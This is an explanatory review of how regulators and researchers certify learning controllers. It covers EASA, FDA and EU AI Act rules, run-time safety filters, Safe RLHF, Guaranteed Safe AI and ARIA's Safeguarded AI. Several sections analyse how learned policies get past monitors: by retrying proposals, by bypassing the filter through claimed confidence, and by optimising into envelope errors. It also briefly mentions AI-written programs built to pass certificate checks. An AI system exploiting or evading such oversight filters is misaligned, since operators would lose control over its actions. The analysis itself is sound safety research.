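EASA published the first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA will extend them to reinforcement learning later. A controller trained by reinforcement learning is therefore outside the proposal, even if its developer freezes it.

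Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning to the agency's guidance. It also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge, and Level 3 systems, whose human users may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA's next step is to consolidate the guidance.

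The inclusion of reinforcement learning does not in itself permit learning in service. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then frozen counts as learned AI in the FAA's terms. A policy of this kind appears to have run the Japanese distillation column.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes several ideas that would matter for such a policy:

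- EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. It asks developers to state precisely the conditions in which the system will operate and to manage the remaining uncertainty.
- An independent system may take over the supervision of a Level 3 system from a person. This resembles the monitor in run-time assurance, described earlier.
- Developers may collect evidence from "shadow operations", which appear to match the stage at which a policy runs without acting.
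- A system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall may qualify for a required assurance level one step lower, though never where its failure would be catastrophic.

The last idea is the most debatable for a hard constraint, because an average benefit is little evidence about the worst case. The exclusion of catastrophic failures removes much of that concern. The paper is also not binding, so developers can use it to see what to prepare for, but not yet as a route to approval.

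### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If the original submission included a *predetermined change control plan* that the FDA authorised, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

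The FDA authorised the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Guidance for AI devices appeared in December 2024, and Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the final version to 18 August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

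The insulin policy from the section on statistical tests shows what these parts might contain. Its authorised settings are $CF=12.5$ and $CR=10$, and a smaller value of either means a larger dose.

1. The *description of modifications* states what may change. For example, $CF$ may move between 11 and 14 and $CR$ between 9 and 11.
2. The *modification protocol* states how to make and test each change. It might require 60 days of data and a test showing with 95% confidence that low blood sugar will not become more common.
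3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

For the meal and blood sugar reading in the earlier example, lowering only $CF$ to 11 raises the dose by 5.5%, and lowering only $CR$ to 9 raises it by 6.7%. Lowering both raises it by 12%, so a manufacturer that tested each change separately would not have tested the largest permitted dose.

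The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 text, explains how specific a plan should be. The protocol has to cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and a table should link every modification to the relevant methods. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. These changes must keep the device within its intended use and should maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness.

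A plan must also state whether updates are manual or automatic, and whether they apply to all devices or only locally. Automatic updates are allowed in principle, but the FDA says they add complexity and suggests guardrails that define the range within which a device may update itself. It also encourages manufacturers to discuss such plans with it before submitting them. A device that retrains itself on one patient's data within such guardrails would be learning while in service.

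In the webinar's main example, software highlights possible cancers in images from a device used with an imaging drug. The plan allows retraining to make the software faster if two measures of accuracy do not fall below a set level. A retrained version is 20% faster and statistically equivalent in accuracy, so the manufacturer can introduce it without a new submission. Using the software with a different dose of the drug requires a new submission, because the plan does not mention this change and it could significantly affect safety.

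Two rules guard against bio-creep, the gradual decline described earlier. The impact assessment compares every modified version with the unmodified device. And a competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised.

### Devices that adapt to their user

Some authorised devices adapt without a software update. The iLet, an automated insulin-dosing system that the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with only the patient's body weight and then adjusts its dosing to that patient's glucose readings. The adjustment rule is part of the cleared software, so the device can change its dose settings in normal operation, but a change to the rule itself would be a modification.

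This is close to approving a learning process, though a narrow one. Engineers wrote the rule and chose which quantities it may adjust. They can simulate it on many virtual patients and test it in a clinical trial, and the rule will stay the same when patients later use it. A neural network that retrains all its weights can change its response to any input, so a trial of the network in one state provides much weaker evidence about its later states.

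### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not proposed policy and does not address control policies trained by reinforcement learning. But it raises a question that applies to any changing system, namely whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards.

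The paper would grade risk by how serious a wrong output would be and by how autonomous the software is, from only providing information to acting entirely on its own. A controller that doses a drug without supervision would rank near the top of both scales, where the case for accepting more uncertainty is weakest.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that under the present rules a design change after release triggers new verification, but a device that changes continuously, or whose performance drifts, may never have a distinct change to trigger it. Lenz suggests that change control plans could help. An earlier FDA guidance said that data collected after approval could settle some open questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to approve devices on that basis.

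Comments closed on 19 October. Covington thinks formal policy may take months or years, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on changing AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance several years later.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to many industries and puts its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* (2026) describes two groups of high-risk systems, AI in products that EU safety law already covers and AI in certain sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure. Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

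Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in service, a change does not count as one if the provider predetermined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. That documentation must describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

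The Article mentions continued learning, which the FDA's guidance treats as one kind of automatic update. But the Article doesn't specify how narrow the provider's description has to be. An assessor could calculate the worst case from a statement that a braking policy may start braking 50 m to 60 m before the wall at 20 m/s, but not from a statement that the policy "will improve its efficiency with experience".

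The exception matters only once the high-risk requirements apply. The Act as adopted set their start dates as 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to, at the latest, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

For civil aviation, Article 108 of the Act requires EU rules to take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section. For systems that keep learning, Section 2 requires developers to control feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, but the exception for planned changes is in a different section. A medical device could therefore keep learning within a plan under the Act, while an aircraft system would need a similar exception in aviation rules.

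### What each regime approves

| Regime | Object of approval | Changes allowed without a new approval | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, learned AI | One version | None to the learned model | Excluded by definition |
| FAA, learning AI | The learning itself, by methods still under research | Undecided | The subject of the research |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 (proposed) | Systems at Levels 1 and 2 that use supervised or unsupervised learning | Left to the rules for each area of aviation | Left out of the earlier Concept Paper Issue 02 |
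| FDA, change control plan | A version and a bounded set of changes | Listed changes that pass the agreed tests | Possible through automatic updates with guardrails |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | A system and the changes its provider has planned | Changes described at the first assessment | Explicitly covered |

Approving a learning process differs from approving a set of changes partly in how many possible versions of the device the reviewer must consider. If a plan permits three values of $CF$ and three of $CR$, the reviewer can examine all nine combinations before the device goes on sale. If it permits any value within a range, the reviewer may still be able to prove that a property holds across the whole range. If it permits any weights that a training algorithm might produce, the reviewer can judge only the algorithm, its data and the test that each update must pass.

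### For and against approving changes in advance

Waiting for approval also carries risks. If a braking policy responds late on wet roads, every vehicle using it keeps the fault until the regulator approves a correction. With a plan agreed in advance, the developer could retrain the policy, run the agreed tests and release the correction in days. The FAA likewise notes that data from service can quickly reveal deficiencies in a product and show how urgently they need correcting.

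A plan also makes the developer choose the acceptance test before seeing the results, which prevents them from lowering the standard after a promising update narrowly fails. The protocol still has to limit the total error rate over repeated tests, as described earlier.

A long plan allows too many versions of a device for a reviewer to examine each one. Ten optional changes allow $2^{10}=1{,}024$ versions, while three allow only eight. The FDA's advice to keep plans short and assess changes together is a sensible response, but it means that a plan can't cover open-ended learning.

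Advance approval also relies on tests designed for conditions that may change. Suppose a plan requires every new braking policy to pass tests on 3,000 recorded approaches, all from dry roads. If the vehicles then start operating in a wetter region, updates will still pass and the plan will still authorise them. A reviewer who saw each update might ask about the new region, but only if the submission mentioned it. A good plan would therefore lapse when operating conditions leave a stated range.

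Monitoring after release is a poor substitute for evidence gathered beforehand when a single failure is unacceptable. Suppose an update raises the crash rate from 1 in 100,000 trips to 1 in 1,000, and the fleet makes 500 trips a day. The first crash will come after about two days on average, and counting crashes cannot reveal the problem before then. Recording the distance left after each stop could give some warning. For a soft constraint, such as energy use or average wear, a few bad days may be acceptable in exchange for faster improvement.

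Advance approval is therefore easiest to justify when a regulator can bound the worst permitted change. A plan for the vehicle could let the developer retrain the task policy every night while a fixed filter keeps a gap of at least $v^2/8$. If the regulator has verified that filter for any policy, a bad update can only make the ride slower or less comfortable. A plan that also let the system shrink the gap using data from dry roads would be much harder to justify.

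## Whether a validated envelope makes any learner safe

A developer who retrains a policy every night behind a fixed filter relies on a simple argument. The filter lets through only actions that keep the plant inside the envelope, and the plant is safe as long as it stays inside. Nothing in this argument depends on how good the policy is, so the developer may retrain or replace the policy without redoing the safety case. The argument does depend on five premises:

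1. The constraints cover every harm that matters.
2. The plant behaves as the model behind the envelope predicts.
3. The filter knows the plant's state accurately enough.
4. Every action passes through the filter.
5. The fallback controller works whenever it has to take over.

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (September 2026), Wan, Xie and colleagues worked out when a validated envelope makes any learner safe. Their theorem covers anything that proposes actions, including a neural network, a language model or an adversary that knows the plant's true state better than the filter does. It also rules out a common way of building filters.

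### Why checking one action at a time fails

Some filters estimate whether an action is safe, for example with a learned critic or a batch of random simulations. Suppose such a filter wrongly accepts an unsafe action with probability $\alpha=5\%$. If the policy proposes one action per step, an unsafe one gets through at most 5% of the time. But many planners simply propose another action when the filter refuses the first. If every available action is unsafe and the filter's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ proposals gets through is

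$$1-(1-\alpha)^k,$$

which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. This is the arithmetic of testing many candidate policies, except that it now applies within a single control step. The planner needs no bad intent, because retrying is enough. If the errors are not independent, the probability can be as high as $k\alpha$ (up to 100%), or it can stay at 5% if the filter makes the same error about every action.

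Choosing the best of many accepted actions has a similar effect. In the cooling trials described earlier, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, removed those that its networks predicted would break a limit, and chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. A combination that only just passed had about a 16% chance of breaking the limit. That figure doesn't bound the risk of the chosen combination, because the search may favour combinations that passed by mistake.

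### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues have the filter compute a set $\hat A$ of permitted actions without relying on the policy's proposals. An action is *viable* if it keeps the constraints and leaves the fallback controller able to take over. The filter is *setwise sound* at level $\bar\alpha$ if the probability that $\hat A$ contains any nonviable action is at most $\bar\alpha$. A policy can then make a thousand proposals per step without raising the risk, since the filter executes only proposals in the set.

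Setwise soundness is provably the exact condition the argument needs at each step. For the worst possible policy, the probability of executing a nonviable action equals the probability that the permitted set contains one. An executed proposal must come from the set, so it can be nonviable only if the set contains a nonviable action. Conversely, a policy that knows the true state can pick a nonviable action whenever the set contains one. The result covers the execution of nonviable actions, some of which cause no accident, so a system without setwise soundness may still turn out to be safe.

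Several filters described earlier already certify sets of actions. A barrier function defines its set with an inequality, and a shield defines its set with a list. Both remain safe however many times the learner retries, provided the model is correct and the filter knows the full state.

Usually the filter knows the state only approximately. It can then keep a region of states that the plant might be in and permit only actions that are viable in all of them. Over a run of $T$ steps, the bound is

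$$\Pr(\text{any violation})\le\Gamma+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t+\eta.$$

- $\Gamma$ bounds the probability that the true state ever leaves the filter's region during the run.
- $\varepsilon_t$ bounds the probability that, at step $t$, the filter permits an action that is not viable throughout the region, for instance because it relies on random sampling.
- $\eta$ bounds the probability that the safety case made at design time fails, for instance because the fallback controller does not work.

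For an hour of driving with 36,000 steps, $\Gamma=0.1\%$, $\varepsilon_t$ of one in a million and $\eta=0.01\%$, the bound is 3.7%, and almost all of it comes from summing the $\varepsilon_t$. If the filter computes the permitted set deterministically, every $\varepsilon_t$ can be zero, and the bound falls to 0.11%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state.

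If a filter estimates 13 quantities with a separate 95% interval for each, and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time.

The bound holds for every policy, even if the policy is replaced mid-run. The policy still determines how well the plant does its task and how often the fallback takes over. The theorem confirms the logic of the argument, but it takes the constraints as given and puts the model and the fallback into $\eta$, which engineers have to estimate by other means.

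### Harms outside the constraints

A filter that keeps a vehicle away from a wall does not protect a pedestrian unless someone has written a constraint about pedestrians. Full braking may also throw a standing passenger to the floor. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* found no single definition of safety and agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care. The participants also discussed small inconveniences that compound into a catastrophic failure. A limit on each step could miss such a failure.

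For an industrial plant, the best reply is that the plant has a narrow purpose and engineers mostly know its hazards, so they can write the constraints down and an outside reviewer can look for gaps. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car never touches a pedestrian" is fairly precise. The filter still needs the pedestrians' positions, so this partly replaces the problem of specifying constraints with the problem of estimating the state.

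### A plant that differs from its model

Suppose the filter assumes braking at 5 m/s² and lets the vehicle come within 40 m of the wall at 20 m/s. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the vehicle hits the wall at

$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times4\times40}\approx 9\ \text{m/s}.$$

The filter worked as designed. A policy that always started braking at 50 m would have stayed safe despite the same fault, so the choice of policy affects safety when the model is wrong.

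Engineers can widen the gap to allow for weaker brakes, but no finite gap covers every fault. They do gain a stated limit, and they can test and maintain the vehicle to meet it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a monitor that checks the model's assumptions during operation and, if they fail, hands over to a backup system that relies on weaker ones. A backup that assumes braking at only 3.5 m/s² needs 57 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it helps only if the main envelope already leaves that much room. The monitor is more useful against gradual wear, which it may detect during gentle stops while there is still time to take the vehicle out of service. *Science of Safe AI* notes that such monitors often have no ground truth to compare with during operation.

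Uncertainty about the model also limits how strong the guarantee can be, however rigorous the proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe under the model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $n = 36{,}000$, this lower bound is about 96.5%.

### States that the sensors cannot tell apart

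Suppose the vehicle is 51 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the policy asks to coast for a tenth of a second. Coasting would bring the vehicle to 49 m. That is safe on a dry road, where it needs 40 m to stop, but not on a wet one, where it needs 50 m. The filter has to decide from a road sensor. For any filter in this position, Wan and colleagues prove that

$$\bar\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge 1.$$

- $\bar\alpha$ is the permitted risk on the wet road, that is, the largest acceptable probability that the set contains a nonviable action such as coasting.
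- $\beta$ is the largest acceptable probability that the filter refuses coasting on the dry road, where it is safe.
- $\delta$ measures how well the sensor distinguishes the two roads. It is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two roads give to any set of readings. It is 0 if the readings don't depend on the road and 1 if they never overlap.

On the wet road, the filter permits coasting with probability at most $\bar\alpha$. Switching to the dry road changes the probability of any decision by at most $\delta$, so the filter permits coasting there with probability at most $\bar\alpha+\delta$. But a useful filter must permit coasting on the dry road with probability at least $1-\beta$, so $1-\beta\le\bar\alpha+\delta$.

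If the sensor is right 95% of the time on either road, $\delta$ is $0.95-0.05=0.9$, so $\bar\alpha$ and $\beta$ must add up to at least 0.1. A filter that follows the sensor reaches this minimum, with $\bar\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 0.05. If the sensor is broken and its readings don't depend on the road, $\delta$ is zero. A filter that permits coasting no more than 1% of the time on the wet road must then refuse it at least 99% of the time on the dry one, however many readings it takes.

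Safe operation is still possible. Engineers can rule out wet roads in advance, for example by keeping the vehicle indoors. Otherwise, the filter can permit only actions that are safe on both wet and dry roads, and hand over to the fallback controller if there are none. For example, an envelope with a 50 m gap is safe without anyone knowing whether the road is wet. With this kind of filter, a better sensor improves performance by allowing more actions.

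### Bypasses and failed fallbacks

If the policy can sometimes reach the brakes without going through the filter, the bound no longer holds. For example, if the filter skips its check when the policy reports high confidence, a policy that always reports full confidence is never checked. The policy's suggestions may safely shrink the permitted set, but they must not enlarge it without a check.

Engineers can meet this premise fairly easily for a vehicle by wiring the brakes and motor so that only the filter can command them. The premise is harder to meet for a plant with many actuators and separate control systems. The theorem assumes a single filter on the only path to the actuators, and Wan and colleagues say that several filters on separate channels would need a new analysis.

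The premise about the fallback controller makes the safety case depend on the policy again, because the policy affects how often the fallback is used. Suppose the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses. With a policy that needs it once in 100 trips, it fails about once in a million trips, but with a policy that needs it ten times per trip, it fails about once in 1,000 trips. The theorem requires $\eta$ to hold for every possible policy, so engineers have to assume the fallback is used as often as the system allows.

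They can keep that number small. If the vehicle must park and wait for an inspection after the third use, $\eta$ has to cover only three uses, which means a failure probability of about 3 in 10,000 per trip. The cooling plants had a stricter rule. After a takeover, their rule-based controller kept control until someone flipped a switch.

Adding a second fallback helps less than it may seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two components that each fail once in $n$ uses fail together only once in $n^2$ uses if their failures are independent. The failures of two fallback controllers that use the same brakes and distance sensor are not independent.

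### Whether optimisation finds the envelope's errors

If an envelope lets a car brake as late as 40 m from a wall when it needs 42 m to stop, a driver who always brakes at 60 m will never discover the error. A policy rewarded for short trips learns to brake as late as the filter allows, so it encounters the error on every trip.

The policy can also seek out the places where the errors are largest. Suppose there are 100 approaches to the wall, and the vehicle needs the same distance to stop on all of them. Engineers estimate this distance separately for each approach, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 m, and add a 2 m margin. On any given approach, the margin is large enough with a probability of about 98%. But the policy learns to use the approach on which the filter lets it brake latest, which is the one with the shortest estimate. The probability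 that the margin is too small there is about 90%.

The policy in this example does not need to understand the filter or deliberately look for faults. The remedy is to choose a margin that covers all the approaches at once, as setwise soundness does for actions. A margin of 3.5 m covers all 100 with a probability of about 98%, so it no longer matters which one the policy picks. This works only for errors that the engineers have measured or bounded, which excludes a patch of ice that nobody considered.

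Optimisation can also make a safety constraint unreliable. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system plans well. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by raising its safety score further. Even then, optimising the task reward can push the policy towards the constraint boundary.

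In one real case, a cooling policy learned to compensate for a disagreement between two thermometers. It would presumably have done the same if the faulty thermometer had been the one used to check the limit.

Optimisation pushes a policy towards the errors in the envelope that allow more reward. Records of an earlier, gentler policy are therefore weak evidence about the edge of the envelope, and an estimate of $\eta$ from one policy's runs may not hold for the next. Engineers have to test the edge itself, for example by making the vehicle stop from the latest point the filter allows, at many speeds and with worn brakes.

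### Constrained training of language models

Developers of general-purpose AI have borrowed parts of this scheme. Many language models learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model trains to score well on it. In 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which has people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The second set of judgements trains a cost model $C$, which gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. For prompts $x$ and answers $y$, the training problem is then essentially

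$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le0.$$

Safe RLHF solves this with the Lagrangian method described earlier, so the limit is a soft constraint. A budget of zero would make the constraint hard if costs could never be negative, but here harmless answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If 95% of answers have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of +10, the average is −0.45 and the constraint holds.

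The cost model is also a learned estimate of human judgement, so it can be wrong about unfamiliar answers. Safe RLHF can make harmful answers rarer, but it has no envelope and no filter to block an individual answer. A filter would need a rule for which answers are harmful, and that rule would need some account of what people do with them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to supply these missing parts for AI in general. They call a system *guaranteed safe* if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

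- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. For the vehicle, this is the dynamics model with its disturbance set.
- A *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable, such as never reaching the wall while moving.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

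The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so the AI system may remain a black box, like the policy behind a filter. The proposal also includes the run-time monitor and backup system mentioned earlier. Another option is to approve a system only for a limited period, since a shorter period leaves less to prove. When the period ends, the system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

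The proposal's examples range from driving to stabilising the climate. One of the narrower ones is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its scale for specifications extends to one that encodes everything humans might want in every context. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has since listed guaranteed safety by design as a research area, but says that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct".

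### Critics of the world model and the specification

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the most serious threats well enough to turn such proofs into guarantees about the world. On this view, predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with good models, someone would have to measure the starting conditions in enough detail.

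Dickson also points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even flawless software would leave about 80% of the risk.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that using a world model and a specification only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even small language models are far too large to verify. This is a good argument against proofs about a model's weights, but a weaker one against a verifier that checks only outputs.

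Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the claim that the world is too complex, and they give three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one.
- The most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably. If such systems can predict the world well enough to do that, accurate world models must be possible.
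- Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit so that others can challenge them.

The third reply partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, since an explicit assumption is easier to check than a hidden one, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee would be strong enough to be useful. The second reply is less convincing, because an AI system's understanding of the world may be in a form that people can't inspect, and a system can carelessly cause harm it didn't predict.

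The first reply works only if the theories under consideration include the true one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) studies a system that keeps many candidate theories of the world, updates their probabilities from data, and estimates how likely an action is to cause harm. Its analysis assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects to Guaranteed Safe AI on this point, because a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if every available world model is wrong in the same way. The vehicle's filter would have this problem if it considered several theories about dry roads and none about wet ones.

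Because people are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. This treats human behaviour like wind in a disturbance set, and can fail in the same way if the set is too large. For example, if the set includes a reader who might misuse any answer, the verifier will reject every answer.

Some of the disagreement is about scope. Dickson's argument is strong against a guarantee that a DNA sequence cannot cause harm, and one of the proposal's examples involves bounding a sequence's risk of harmful applications. But a synthesiser can refuse to make a fixed list of pathogens without simulating the human body. Its safety would still depend on whether the list is complete, much as the vehicle's filter depends on its constraints.

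### Filters for software agents

An AI agent that acts through software is closer to a plant with a filter, because each action is an explicit command. *Containment Verification* (2026) develops formal proofs about the boundary through which such an agent acts, covering properties that engineers can state in terms of the commands, their arguments and the modelled state of the system. Such a filter could prevent an agent from making any payment above £100, but it could not establish that an email is honest. The paper also describes a specification that passed every check while leaving the running system's safety unmonitored. Engineers therefore have to check that the proved property applies to the running system.

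Agents that write programs are also hard to certify, because a program can postpone a forbidden action indefinitely. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a program that searches for the solution to a puzzle and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. No general procedure can determine whether every such puzzle has a solution, so no system of checkable certificates can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

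A filter can still be reliable if it approves only programs that come with a valid certificate and rejects the rest, just as a cautious envelope excludes some safe states. The theorem therefore limits how many safe programs a reliable filter can let through. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficult cases were adversarial rather than typical. That is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for programs written by an AI system trying to get past the filter.

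For vehicles and robots, Zheng and colleagues propose using language models and similar systems to interpret scenes and suggest plans, but not to control the machine directly. A monitor and a verified controller would stand between the suggestions and the actuators. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a symbolic description of an open environment is often incomplete, and they want components to report "unknown" instead of guessing.

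### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

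The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the programme cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI systems. General models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and would probably gain the needed skills anyway. The current director, Ammann, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for that strand went to tools for modelling and proof instead. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

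According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, by December 2026 the agency had dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes and was spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Projects from the first round, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end. ARIA says that its original plan was based on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption proved false.

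These reasons concern the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that adequate world models are impossible. But the programme will now do less to find out whether they are possible for physical systems. Software is an easier case because the code already provides much of the model. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

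Ammann also accepts part of the critics' case. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. Dickson had similarly predicted that AI would help prove theorems long before it helped model the world. Dickson also objected that a proof about one machine is of little use if a buyer can't tell whether the machine in front of them is the same one, which the thesis lists as an open problem.

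Dalrymple, now a technical adviser to Safeguarded AI, has become more pessimistic about timing. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quoted Dalrymple as saying that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. Dalrymple thinks the next best option is to control these systems and limit the damage they can do. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its thesis still lists controllers with a run-time monitor and a backup among the applications the programme hopes to reach as its tools mature.
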